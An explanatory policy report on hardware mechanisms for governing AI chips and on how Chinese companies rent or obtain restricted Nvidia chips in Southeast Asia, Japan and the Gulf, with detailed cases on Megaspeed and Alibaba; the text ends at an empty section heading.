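# Renting AI chips offshore as an alternative to tampering with governed chips

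## What is a governed AI chip, and why compare breaking one with renting abroad?

A governed AI chip is an AI processor with built-in mechanisms that report on or limit where it runs, who uses it, or what they run on it. Interest in these mechanisms comes largely from export controls. The United States restricts which advanced AI chips companies headquartered in China may buy, but smugglers still take some of those chips to China. A chip that gave evidence of its location, or stopped working without a renewed licence, would be worth less to a smuggler.

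A restricted company, one that export rules bar from buying advanced AI chips, has two broad ways around this kind of mechanism. It can tamper with the chip or its server until the mechanism no longer works. Or it can pay a data centre in Malaysia, the Gulf or another third country to use the same class of chip over a network, without owning or importing anything. How tamper-resistant a governed chip needs to be depends a good deal on how easy it is to rent one.

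### The chips and the controls

An AI accelerator is a chip designed to multiply large grids of numbers, doing many calculations in parallel. Training and running an AI model both consist mostly of this arithmetic. The American company Nvidia designs the best-known accelerators, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them. Nvidia's recent generations are Hopper (which includes the H100 and H200), Blackwell and Vera Rubin.

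Developers wire many of these chips together. The most advanced systems typically use more than 100,000 H100s, according to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a survey that grew out of a workshop of security, machine-learning and policy researchers. The survey also explains that governments focus on hardware because chips are physical objects and only a few companies can make the best ones, whereas anyone can copy an algorithm or a dataset.

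The US controls date from October 2022, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, has since widened them, with some reversals. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the Biden administration issued a worldwide licensing scheme, the AI Diffusion Rule, in January 2025. The Trump administration announced four months later that it would not enforce the rule, but BIS formally rescinded most of it only in November 2026. Policy on individual chips has also changed. Washington halted exports of the H20, a processor Nvidia designed to fit under the US limits for China, in April 2025 and reversed itself three months later, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*.

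AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report, states that the US has reviewed H200 exports to China case by case since January 2026, with a 25 per cent tariff on chips that pass through the United States on the way. The US approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, then stopped shipping them without giving a reason. Beijing has held back approval for large-scale imports because it wants Chinese companies to depend less on American technology. As a result, about 600,000 H200s reportedly sit in Hong Kong, while several large internet companies have received about 10,000 each.

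Those figures do not fit together well. For 600,000 chips, $2.4 billion comes to $4,000 a chip, far below the price of an H200, so either the stock built up over more than one quarter or the count is too high. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, adds that US licenses allow each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which must stay outside the mainland.

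The arrangement covers Hopper chips, but PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs* lists China among the countries where export of the newer Blackwell generation is banned or restricted. A restricted company may therefore lawfully own thousands of H200s and still be unable to order the chips it most wants. Since 19 November 2026, another BIS rule, the remote-access rule, has required licences for chips in data centres that serve Chinese companies at scale.

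### Two units of computing power

US export rules measure a chip by its total processing performance (TPP): trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the operation, which is the number of binary digits in each number the chip works on. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives the H100's peak rate as 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second. The sum is then

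1,979 × 8 = 15,832,

or about 15,800 TPP. Multiplying by the bit length keeps the score steady when a chip switches to longer numbers. The H100 does about half as many operations per second on 16-bit numbers, and half the rate times twice the length gives the same result. For a whole data centre one adds up the chips, so the threshold of 12 million TPP in the remote-access rule corresponds to about 760 H100s.

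Researchers estimating a company's or country's computing power tend to prefer a more intuitive unit, the H100-equivalent. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, calculates it by dividing a chip's peak 8-bit rate by the H100's. One GB200, a Blackwell chip, counts as 2.53 H100-equivalents, or about 40,000 TPP.

Both units measure theoretical arithmetic performance and leave out memory. The H200 counts as exactly 1.00 H100-equivalents, although it has more and faster memory than the H100, which matters a lot for running large models. H100-equivalents still give a sense of scale. The H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong would amount to 600,000 of them, about a third of the 1.74 million that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.

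### Four mechanisms

Location verification works by timing. A server in a known place sends the chip a challenge, the chip signs its reply with a private key that no other chip has, and the server measures the delay. Signals in optical fibre cover roughly 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometres away. Several servers can narrow down the region.

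An owner can easily slow a reply down, but that only makes the location less certain, and O'Gara and colleagues point out that a regulator could respond by assuming the worst. Speeding a reply up is harder but possible to a degree, because practical schemes allow for the detours of ordinary internet traffic, and a private fibre link avoids them. The key is a worse weakness, because an owner who can read it out and load it onto another device can have that device answer challenges from Singapore while the chip works in Shenzhen.

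Expiring licences go further, because they can stop a chip from working. Each licence is a cryptographic key that unlocks a fixed amount of computation, unlike an export licence, which is a government's permission to ship. Once the chip has done that much computation, it shuts down or slows until the owner obtains another key. In the design that O'Gara and colleagues describe, the chip checks the issuer's signature to prevent forgery, a serial number that rises with each licence to prevent reuse, and a device number that ties each licence to one chip. A regulator who learned that a chip had gone missing could refuse to renew its licence.

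Any such licence needs a meter, and metering can also be used on its own. The chip counts something that tracks its workload, such as clock cycles, energy or data moved to and from memory, and signs the readings so that an outsider can trust them. One chip's readings are of little use alone. A single H100 at its peak 8-bit rate would need about 1,600 years to perform 10^26 operations, the level at which a since-revoked US executive order required developers to report a training run. An auditor therefore has to know which chips were used in a run and add up the readings from all of them.

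Limits on cluster size address that problem directly, because training a large model requires fast links among thousands of chips. One version, the fixed set, seals a group of chips into a pod with fast connections inside and very slow ones to anything outside. Another gives each chip a cryptographic identity and caps how many others it may exchange data with. Only an authorised body can raise the cap.

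Limiting the workload itself is more ambitious. In *Part II* of a three-part design study, Petrie and Aarne (2025) propose an auditable "guarantee processor" that would sit beside the accelerator, monitor the data going in and out, and block work that broke agreed rules. A secure enclosure would protect it. They argue that visible traces of tampering are enough if the aim is only to verify past use, but that to control future use, the enclosure has to permanently disable the accelerator before an attacker can get through.

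### What is in shipped products

Very little of this is on sale, and what Nvidia offers is voluntary. Its Fleet Intelligence service became generally available in May 2026 (Converge Digest, 2026). Nvidia says customers install a software agent on their own servers. The agent lists their chips by site, reports usage, temperature and faults, and cannot change any settings. On Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, it also runs a signed check, daily or on demand, that nobody has altered the chip's firmware (the low-level code that controls it). Hopper chips get the monitoring without that check.

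Before the launch, TechInformed, citing Reuters, reported that the tool would also estimate a chip's location from how long it takes to communicate with Nvidia's servers, starting with Blackwell chips. Nvidia does not mention that feature in its description of the released product. A smuggler also has no reason to install the agent. When Nvidia announced the service in December 2025, it stressed that its chips contain no hardware tracking, kill switches or backdoors. It has argued elsewhere that built-in kill switches create single points of failure that an adversary could exploit.

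The other precedents come from less adversarial settings. Alphabet reportedly tracks the location of its in-house AI chips across its data centres (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*). Intel's licensing system, Intel On Demand, charges customers to unlock features of a processor they already have. Modern accelerators already count many of the quantities a regulator would want metered, but secure, signed reports of total computation for an outside authority are still only a proposal. Cluster limits, workload limits and expiring licences for AI accelerators are also still proposals.

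New hardware would take years to have much effect. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding it to all the leading chip designs would take one to four years, and that older chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to drop out of frontier use. Firmware would be quicker, because they think an update might make existing accelerators depend on periodic authorisation. This would need help from Nvidia or another component maker, and it would rely on whatever physical security the chips already have.

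Congress may soon pass the Chip Security Act, which would require exporters to equip advanced chips with a "chip security mechanism" within a year of enactment. Negotiators are considering it for the annual defence bill, whose final text is due this month. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the act's tracking mandates potentially infeasible. But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia representatives told him privately that the company could implement them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster's original idea, which he described to Reuters in 2025, also included stopping unlicensed chips from starting up.

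Rehman (2026) notes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that, under the version of the bill a House committee passed in March 2026, periodic on-site audits count as a security mechanism and the Commerce Department picks which kind to require. Congress could therefore pass the bill without any change to the chips.

### The price of the next route

O'Gara and colleagues write that regulators will probably need strong evidence that a mechanism is "sufficiently costly" to circumvent. How costly is sufficient depends on the alternatives, because a restricted company wants computing power and will take the cheapest route that gives it enough. Once tampering costs more than another such route, making it even more expensive adds no protection.

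Suppose, with invented numbers, that an hour on an H100-class chip costs $3 when rented abroad and $2 on a smuggled chip with its lock disabled. If engineers make the lock harder to break and the smuggled chip's cost rises to $3, the buyer pays a dollar more per hour. Raising that cost further to $30 achieves almost nothing more, because the buyer can still rent for $3. A better lock cannot raise the buyer's cost above that of the cheapest alternative. Governments can also raise the price of the alternative, which is roughly the aim of the remote-access rule. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to prevent companies from using remote computing in third countries to get around the limits on physical shipments.

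This benchmark is rough. Rental capacity may run out, and the next chip then has to come from somewhere else at a higher price. Renters also depend on a provider who can cut off access, so some buyers will pay extra for hardware they control. Some mechanisms have purposes that renting does not undermine in the same way, such as letting two governments check each other's compliance with a treaty on AI development. For a treaty mechanism, the relevant comparison is with other ways of cheating on the treaty.

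It also matters where the company starts.

The first case is a company that already holds governed chips. It has already paid for them, so it can ignore the purchase price and compare only the cost of breaking and running them with the cost of renting abroad. A Chinese company with licensed chips that must stay outside the mainland would be in this position if the chips had a location lock and it wanted to bring them home. Its supplier could stop deliveries if it discovered the tampering. The company therefore fits what O'Gara and colleagues, using an existing classification, call a covert adversary, which is willing to spend substantial sums on an attack but anxious not to get caught.

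A company that must first smuggle its chips spends more and takes more risk. It pays the smuggler's mark-up and could have the chips seized before it can try to break the lock. If it then fails to break the lock, the chips are useless to it. Location verification and expiring licences are aimed mainly at this buyer. Once the chips are inside China, the company may not care who finds out, so the protection has to withstand an open attack with plenty of time and equipment.

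The cost of breaking a governed chip does not matter to a company that has none and cannot get any. It can rent abroad, buy the Chinese-made chips that James describes as cornering the domestic market, or go without. A perfectly tamper-proof Nvidia chip would not change these options.

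## How do Chinese companies rent restricted chips in Southeast Asia and Japan?

A Chinese company that rents chips abroad may sign only one contract, but it depends on several other businesses. One buys the servers, another provides a building with enough electricity, and someone runs the machines. Until November 2026, they could lawfully do this for a Chinese customer, who never had to buy, import or own a chip.

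### Who does what

Nvidia sells its chips to server makers, which build them into machines and sell those to cloud providers in countries such as Malaysia. Many of these providers are neoclouds, young companies that do little besides rent out AI chips. A standard server holds eight Hopper chips, but several of the recent deals involve the NVL72, a rack of 72 Blackwell chips wired together.

The provider often leases a hall with power and cooling from a data-centre landlord and installs its own servers there. The Chinese company, or a subsidiary it has set up in Singapore, then signs a service contract with the provider and pays for computing power rather than hardware. Chinese customers have reserved much of the region's new capacity for five to seven years, according to Tan's *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2026).

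Neoclouds usually wait for a guaranteed customer before they buy Nvidia chips, and the customer provides the guarantee by paying a deposit (Stanciuc 2026, *US blacklists Alibaba’s Singapore unit Apex over its Megaspeed ties*). A Chinese tenant can therefore get a cluster built, and put up a good part of the money, without being a party to the chip sale.

Once the servers are running, the tenant's engineers log in from China. Moving the training data to the site can be slow. A petabyte (a million gigabytes) takes about nine days to send over a connection of 10 gigabits per second, and a large training set can be several petabytes. The Wall Street Journal reported that in 2025, engineers from one Chinese company instead carried their data on hard drives to Malaysia, where the company had rented servers through a subsidiary in Singapore.

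The finished model is much smaller. A model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) takes up one terabyte if each parameter is stored in one byte. The same connection can transfer that in under 15 minutes. The company can then run the model in China on whatever chips it has.

### Why it was legal

The chip sale was legal because the buyer was neither in China nor headquartered there. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department had drafted a rule to curb sales to Malaysia and Thailand, where it feared diversion, but shelved it. The lease was an ordinary property contract. The service contract fell outside the rules because BIS's powers center on the movement of physical goods, and rented chips stay where they are. Uploading data and downloading a model did not count as exporting a chip either.

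Tan points out that Chinese companies could legally rent the same chips inside the United States. They probably preferred third countries because the US government can collect intelligence more easily at home. BIS could have attached remote-use conditions to its chip export licences, but it had not done so when Tan wrote in May 2026.

The US introduced rules in 2023 to curb shipments of restricted chips that others acquire on behalf of Chinese companies, according to AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026), a Reuters report. So it mattered whether the provider was a real cloud business renting out its own machines or a front for a Chinese buyer. The two can be hard to tell apart when a single customer pays a large enough deposit.

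Host governments have added few obstacles. Malaysia requires no licence to import AI chips and does not make data centres disclose their end users, as Teoh (2026) reports in *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling*. Since July 2025 it has required a permit to ship American AI chips out of the country, but this anti-smuggling measure does not affect customers who rent the chips remotely. Nvidia, by contrast, requires its cloud partners to provide some information about their customers and to limit Chinese business to 49 per cent of the services they offer.

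### INF Tech's chain in Indonesia

In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that develops AI for finance, health and scientific uses, had gained access to about 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia. According to Tom's Hardware's summary of the investigation, Nvidia sold the chips to the server maker Aivres in California. A company in Jakarta operates them in 32 racks of 72 chips each and rents them to INF Tech.

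Aivres has ownership ties to Inspur, one of China's largest server makers, which the US government blacklisted in 2023 over concerns that it was acquiring American technology for China's military. Nvidia could still sell to Aivres because a sale to a company operating inside the United States is not an export, even if the company has a foreign parent. Although the supplier was linked to a blacklisted Chinese company and the final tenant was Chinese, lawyers consider the arrangement completely legal, according to Tom's Hardware.

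Nvidia has since told Reuters that it was completing its due diligence on Aivres and did not plan to sell to the company, according to a Reuters article that AsiaOne carried on 1 December 2026. Aivres and Inspur did not respond to Reuters.

Tan doubts that a rental of this size matters much for frontier AI, since 2,300 Blackwells are enough to fine-tune a leading model but "orders of magnitude" too few to train a new one. That seems a little too dismissive. At 2.53 H100-equivalents each, INF Tech's chips amount to about 5,800 H100s, while the most advanced systems typically use more than 100,000, or about 17 times as many.

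### Clusters for ByteDance and Tencent

Aolani, a Malaysian cloud operator, plans to install 500 NVL72 racks for ByteDance, the parent of TikTok, to rent, according to TechRepublic's *ByteDance’s $2.5B AI Chip Deal Tests US Export Controls* (2026), which takes its figures from Tom's Hardware. The racks would hold 36,000 chips, equivalent to roughly 91,000 H100s, in a build-out worth more than $2.5 billion. Nvidia said it had no objection and that the deal complied with US export controls. The article does not include a response from ByteDance. It was published in March 2026, when the cluster was still a plan, so what is running now may differ.

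Aolani previously operated about $100 million worth of hardware, so the ByteDance cluster would make up about 96 per cent of its equipment by value. That is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's 49 per cent cap on Chinese business. Aolani may have found other large customers, or Nvidia may measure the cap differently or not apply it strictly. In any case, a percentage cap does little to limit the total hardware Chinese companies can rent if providers can grow by a factor of 25 for one tenant.

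ByteDance reportedly has a similar arrangement with Oracle in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. Oracle is a large American cloud company, so Chinese companies can rent chips this way without going through a small, little-known local provider.

The route can also work in Japan, a close US ally with export controls of its own. According to Tan, Tencent, which runs the messaging service WeChat, agreed in December 2025 to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 Blackwell B200 chips. The deal would give Tencent the equivalent of 30,000 to 40,000 H100s. The evidence is thinner than for INF Tech, because Tan gives these terms in a single sentence and doesn't name the provider or report a reply from Tencent.

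Tan also counts at least eleven Chinese state-linked entities that have sought restricted US technology through cloud services in third countries. They may not have gained access, but the demand evidently extends beyond consumer internet companies.

### Moonshot and the servers in Thailand

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model on 16 July 2026. It scored nearly as high on benchmarks as the latest systems from Anthropic and OpenAI. Six days later Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused Moonshot on X of distilling Anthropic's Fable, which means training a model on Fable's outputs. He also accused the company of obtaining restricted Nvidia hardware through Thailand.

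Accounts of the second charge differ. Quartz (2026) reports that Kratsios accused Moonshot of acquiring restricted Blackwell-generation servers in Thailand, whereas *White House Alleges Moonshot AI Conducted ‘Covert Industrial Distillation’ of Anthropic’s Fable* (Park, 2026) reports that he accused the company of accessing them. In Stanciuc's account, the charge was that Moonshot both illegally obtained Nvidia's best hardware and accessed it remotely through an unnamed party in Thailand.

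Moonshot probably broke US export rules if it bought the servers or had somebody buy them on its behalf. If it logged in to machines that belonged to a Thai provider, as INF Tech had done in Indonesia, that was still legal in July 2026.

So far the Thai claim is one official's allegation. Kratsios did not coordinate his post with the Commerce Department, which enforces the rules in question, according to a Bloomberg report that Stanciuc cites. Moonshot had not responded when Park wrote, a few days before it published the model's weights. China's Commerce Ministry flatly rejected the distillation charge and argued that distillation is widespread in both countries, according to *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

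BIS followed up with a formal investigation into whether Chinese firms like Moonshot were accessing advanced US chips, as Schwartz reported in *U.S. Investigates Chinese AI Companies’ Access to Chips Amid Moonshot Accusations*. An administration official described talks about putting Moonshot on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's trade blacklist, as preliminary. By August, BIS's enforcement arm was drawing up two lists: countries with black markets that move chips into China, and countries where Chinese companies use chips remotely. The second list was unusual for an enforcement team because remote use was not yet an offence.

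### Alibaba's deposits

Tan writes that Alibaba and ByteDance "seem" to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. The hedge is appropriate because outsiders can trace the money much more easily than they can confirm where a model was trained, though they can trace Alibaba's money in unusual detail.

Alibaba rents computing power abroad through Apex Enterprise Solutions, a subsidiary it set up in Singapore in July 2023. In January 2024 Apex signed a service agreement with Megaspeed, a Singapore neocloud. The agreement was meant to supply Alibaba with rented computing power, a person close to the company told Bloomberg, whose reporting Stanciuc summarises. Apex advanced Megaspeed as much as $474 million on 18 June 2024, and Megaspeed began importing Nvidia chips within a week. Bloomberg found the payment in Singapore corporate records and the timing of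 the imports in customs data. The unnamed person said the payment was an ordinary deposit.

Megaspeed also offered shares in its Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, as collateral for Apex's money. Speedmatrix pledged specified IT and network equipment to Apex in case it failed to meet its obligations, according to corporate records described by Cheong and Liang (2026) in *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny*. The pledge was still active on 11 November 2026. If the equipment includes the Nvidia servers, a default could give a Chinese company's subsidiary a claim on restricted chips, which renting is supposed to avoid.

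Much larger sums followed. Reuters reviewed 110 internal Megaspeed contract approvals from 2024 and 2025, which add up to US$13.3 billion (16.7 billion Singapore dollars, the figure in AsiaOne's headline). The total includes deposits, loans, amendments and overlapping transactions, so it is neither revenue nor a count of completed deals. According to The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026), a Reuters summary of the largest entries, Apex's part includes:

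- refundable deposits of $2.12 billion for 615 computing modules and $1.52 billion for 440 Blackwell systems, both recorded in March 2025 under an agreement that runs to March 2028;
- a $445 million agreement for 2,248 computing modules;
- a $1.1 billion supplement for 44,820 petaflops of capacity, due by 28 February 2026 (a petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second);
- about $340 million for 625 systems in Indonesia.

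"Module" and "system" evidently cover machines of very different sizes. The two large deposits both come to about $3.45 million a unit, which only makes sense for a full rack. In the $445 million agreement, a module comes to about $200,000, so it is probably an eight-chip server.

The hardware purchases look as though Megaspeed made them to fill Apex's orders. Speedmatrix recorded a purchase of 2,248 H200 servers from Aivres, the supplier in the INF Tech chain, and 2,248 is exactly the number of modules in one of Apex's agreements. In July 2025 it also ordered 249 modules of the GB300, a newer Blackwell product. A Blackwell rack of 72 chips performs about 180 petaflops on 16-bit numbers, and

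249 × 180 = 44,820,

which is the capacity in Apex's supplement, to the last digit. Reuters does not make this connection, and the records do not prove that these particular machines were for Alibaba. But two exact matches are unlikely to be a coincidence.

Apex's deposits of $3.45 million a unit were also roughly as large as the cost of a rack. Speedmatrix's price for the GB300 modules was about $3.2 million each, or $3.8 million with additional components. A tenant who deposits the whole price of the machines carries much of the risk that an owner normally would, even if the provider holds the title and has to return the deposit later.

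It is unclear whether that made Megaspeed a buyer on Alibaba's behalf under the 2023 rules. Culper Research, a short-seller that stood to gain if Nvidia's shares fell, alleged in May 2026 that Alibaba may have used Apex to channel billions of dollars into Megaspeed's chip purchases. Reuters has since reported that Apex made about $4.2 billion in advance payments to Megaspeed and other companies for capacity in Southeast Asia. The payments support Culper's claim about the scale of the money, but they could also be deposits from a very large rental customer.

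Speedmatrix agreed in May 2025 to lease 96 megawatts of data-centre capacity from YTL, a Malaysian conglomerate and Nvidia partner, for seven years and $897 million. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) cites a New York Times report that Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a YTL site in Johor. Megaspeed's records do not disclose who used the computing power or whether Chinese companies accessed it remotely, and Reuters could not establish which of the transactions went through. Monthly service agreements of $14 million to $16 million in late 2024 suggest that Apex was already paying rent by then, but none of this shows which models, if any, Alibaba trained.

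### The chips Megaspeed cannot account for

Everything so far fits a rental business, though a lopsided one. But Megaspeed is under criminal investigation because some of its chips may have left its data centres.

The company imported about 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, between its founding in 2023 and November 2025. More than half were Blackwells. Thairath Online, a Thai news site, attributes these figures to Malaysian and Indonesian customs data, and Bloomberg has published most of the underlying reporting. The internal records make the order of magnitude plausible. If each server holds eight chips and each GB300 module is a rack of 72, the largest purchases from Aivres alone come to about 70,000 chips.

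Megaspeed's Malaysian data centres seem to hold tens of thousands fewer chips than the company imported, according to Epoch AI, which cites Bloomberg. Tom's Hardware reports that US officials had noticed a similar mismatch between Megaspeed's imports and the capacity of the data centres it disclosed.

An AI chip needs about 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the server, so 136,000 of them need roughly 200 megawatts, about twice what Speedmatrix leased from YTL. This gap gives investigators a reason to ask where the rest of the chips were plugged in, but it does not show that any are missing, because Megaspeed had other sites in Malaysia and projects in Indonesia and Thailand.

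A gap can have innocent explanations. Chips can be stored in a warehouse until a data hall opens, and a count of Malaysian sites leaves out machines in Indonesia and Thailand. Megaspeed may also have bought chips faster than it could house them. It was considering a second large Malaysian facility, of 100 megawatts, for delivery during 2026.

The other explanation is diversion, which has precedents on this scale. Epoch AI notes that US prosecutors have accused several employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips to a company that redirected the servers to China. The records Reuters reviewed do not show any of Megaspeed's hardware reaching China, but the Straits Times links to a separate report of Blackwell technology in use at a Chinese site tied to Alice Huang, Megaspeed's former head. If that report is right and the equipment came from Megaspeed, it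 would be much stronger evidence of diversion than a gap in the inventory.

Location verification could help establish where chips are, at least for those that still respond to verification requests. But a chip that really was in Johor would pass, even if Alibaba's engineers were using it from China.

Ownership is a further problem. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, traced Megaspeed's ultimate owners through a web of companies and concluded that they may have ties to China. Megaspeed would have needed a US licence for the chips, even if it only meant to rent them out, if its ultimate parent had its headquarters in China, but the C4ADS finding falls well short of showing that.

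The Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) gave the official timeline in a joint statement on 16 November. Commerce began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. The next month, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents inspected the company on site with Singaporean officials and interviewed Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

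Speedmatrix ordered 249 GB300 modules from the server maker Aivres in July 2025, the month after Nvidia stopped selling to Speedmatrix's parent. Reuters could not confirm which orders went through, so the modules may never have arrived. But the order suggests that a chip designer's refusal to sell works only to the extent that the designer controls the server makers it supplies.

Most of these details came out only in November 2026. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned over press reports that Alice Huang had a relationship with him and had helped to arrange smuggling deals. Reuters could not verify the reports, and Nvidia reinstated him 11 days later. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it complies with US export controls and Alice Huang left in August 2025.

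On 23 November the Commerce Department added Megaspeed, Speedmatrix, Apex and four related companies to the Entity List. Anyone who wants to sell them US technology now needs a licence, which the department will deny by default. The department cited a "significant risk" that the companies are or could become involved in diversion. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) notes that the department did not claim any diversion had occurred, and found no reports of criminal charges against Megaspeed. Alibaba called the listing of Apex erroneous, said Apex had never diverted restricted chips, and promised to use every legal avenue to challenge the listing.

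Malaysia's government had already backed away from an early defence of Speedmatrix. On 10 November its trade minister said the company was not under investigation because there was no credible evidence or formal foreign request. Three days later the ministry said it had cleared nobody and was checking with customs whether chips had left the country again. After the US listing, the Malaysian investment authority prepared to advise data-centre operators not to host the seven companies, lease them space or provide them services. One of the three companies that the US had listed under Malaysia, PT Megaspeed International, was an Indonesian subsidiary. The authority had no record of it as an operator or tenant.

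## Can they do the same in the Gulf?

Chinese companies have probably not rented advanced Nvidia chips in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) or Saudi Arabia on any large scale so far. As of early December 2026, there is no reliable public report of one doing so, whereas INF Tech's use of racks in Indonesia is well documented. Both Gulf countries have received far fewer chips than they hoped for. They have also needed US licences for them since 2023, so the US government could object to a tenant before the servers shipped. In July 2026, however, the US dropped that requirement for the UAE's main AI company, which may have opened a legal route for Chinese tenants until the remote-access rule took effect in November.

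### Why the Gulf needed licences and Malaysia did not

The difference goes back to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which extended chip licensing beyond China and other arms-embargoed countries. According to JD Supra's *Commerce Department Strengthens Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Controls*, the aim was to cover countries with a heightened risk of diversion to China. BIS used existing country lists for this purpose, including Country Group D:4, which covers countries of concern for missile technology.

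The UAE was in Country Group D:4, and *Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (Squire Patton Boggs, 2023) also lists Saudi Arabia, Qatar, Kuwait, Bahrain and Oman among the affected countries. The Gulf came under chip licensing partly because of D:4's older purpose, which was to restrict missile technology. The licensing did not cover Malaysia, which turned out to be a much bigger host for Chinese tenants.

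BIS can attach conditions to a licence. It can ask who will use the servers, rule out certain tenants, require regular reports, and hold back the next shipment if the operator breaks the terms. A company selling to a Malaysian provider did not need a licence, so BIS had no licence to attach conditions to.

It is harder to establish whether BIS used Gulf licences to keep Chinese tenants out. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026), a critical analysis, states that export licences did limit China's remote access to data centres in the UAE. Semafor's *Chinese tech companies plant deeper roots in Saudi Arabia* (2026) describes the terms offered to the Gulf as partly aimed at keeping Chinese technology companies out. This conflicts with Tan's statement that chip licences carried no remote-use conditions. Outsiders cannot easily settle the question because BIS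 does not publish individual licences. Tan may have been describing general practice and missed an exception for the Gulf.

### What Washington approved

The clearest published condition on Chinese ties predates the Trump administration. In 2024 Microsoft formed a partnership with G42, the UAE's leading AI company, with the Biden administration's support, according to CSET's *U.S. AI Statecraft*. CEPA's *Mideast AI Bonanza Risks Undercutting US Chip Controls* reports that G42 had to cut ties with Chinese technology firms and engineers in return for access to American technology. That would make it awkward for G42 to rent chips to a Chinese company, though a ban on business ties isn't a published rule about who may rent them.

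President Trump announced much larger deals when he toured the Gulf in May 2025. Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump's AI Deals in the Gulf* noted that important terms remained undisclosed and that the administration may not have settled them yet. SemiAnalysis' *AI Arrives in the Middle East* projected that G42 alone would order hundreds of thousands of AI chips for 2026. Humain, the AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, spoke of 600,000 over three years.

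The approvals were much smaller. On 19 November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain to buy up to 35,000 GB300 chips each (Soliman, 2026, *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia*), enough for a data centre of about 100 megawatts in each country. Each allowance is slightly smaller than the cluster Aolani plans for ByteDance in Malaysia. The department made the sales conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", a phrase that does not specify what G42 and Humain had to promise about their customers.

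Deliveries were slower still. G42 had received only a "first batch" of unspecified size by July 2026, according to Just Security. Humain received at least some Blackwells in December 2025. Fast Company Middle East's *LEAP 2026 marks progress for Saudi Arabia’s AI infrastructure* (2026) reports that Humain's first systems with chips from AMD, Nvidia's main American rival, went live at the end of August 2026. Amazon's cloud arm, AWS, plans to open its first Saudi region this month and to offer up to 50 megawatts with Humain by 2028, according to a notice from the Saudi communications ministry (MCIT), *AWS to Launch First Cloud Infrastructure Region in Saudi Arabia in December* (2026).

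War has also made the region a worse place to build. Iranian drones and missiles hit data centres in the UAE and Bahrain, and when Just Security published its analysis in August, Amazon's servers in both countries had been offline since early March. The analysis estimates that a six-month construction delay, 10 per cent higher building costs and a modest insurance premium would push the returns on an Emirati data centre below those on an American one.

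### The July exemption for G42

On 10 July 2026 BIS moved the UAE from Country Group D:4 to A:5, which otherwise consists of close US allies. BIS kept the old chip licence requirement for most recipients, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *US Extends EAR Enhanced Favourable Treatment to the UAE*. Just Security's description of the move as lifting the restrictions on chip exports to the UAE is therefore too broad.

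The exemption covers three kinds of recipient, which BIS lists in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026):

- Emirati government agencies, though not state-owned companies;
- G42 and its cloud business Core42;
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, along with their subsidiaries.

The rule does not cap volume or reserve any share of the chips for the American companies. G42 and Core42 are supposed to become US companies, and their exemption expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS decides otherwise. BIS also intends to look favourably on licence applications involving MGX, an Emirati investment company.

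The exemption applies only if the final recipient and "all end users" are on the approved list. Export rules generally use "end user" to mean whoever receives and uses the item abroad, which leaves out a customer who only logs in, so this condition probably doesn't exclude Chinese tenants. Just Security evidently reads the July rule the same way, since it concludes that the limits on Chinese remote access disappeared along with the licences.

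If so, G42 could have rented large numbers of newly bought chips to a Chinese company between 10 July and 19 November without asking the US government, provided the work did not fall under other controls, such as those on military uses. There is no public evidence that it did. G42 also had a strong reason to be careful, because it needs BIS's goodwill to keep its exemption after April.

Having an American operator does not rule out Chinese tenants. Oracle, for example, reportedly serves ByteDance in Johor, so the American names on the list are only limited reassurance.

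### Chinese companies in Riyadh and Dubai

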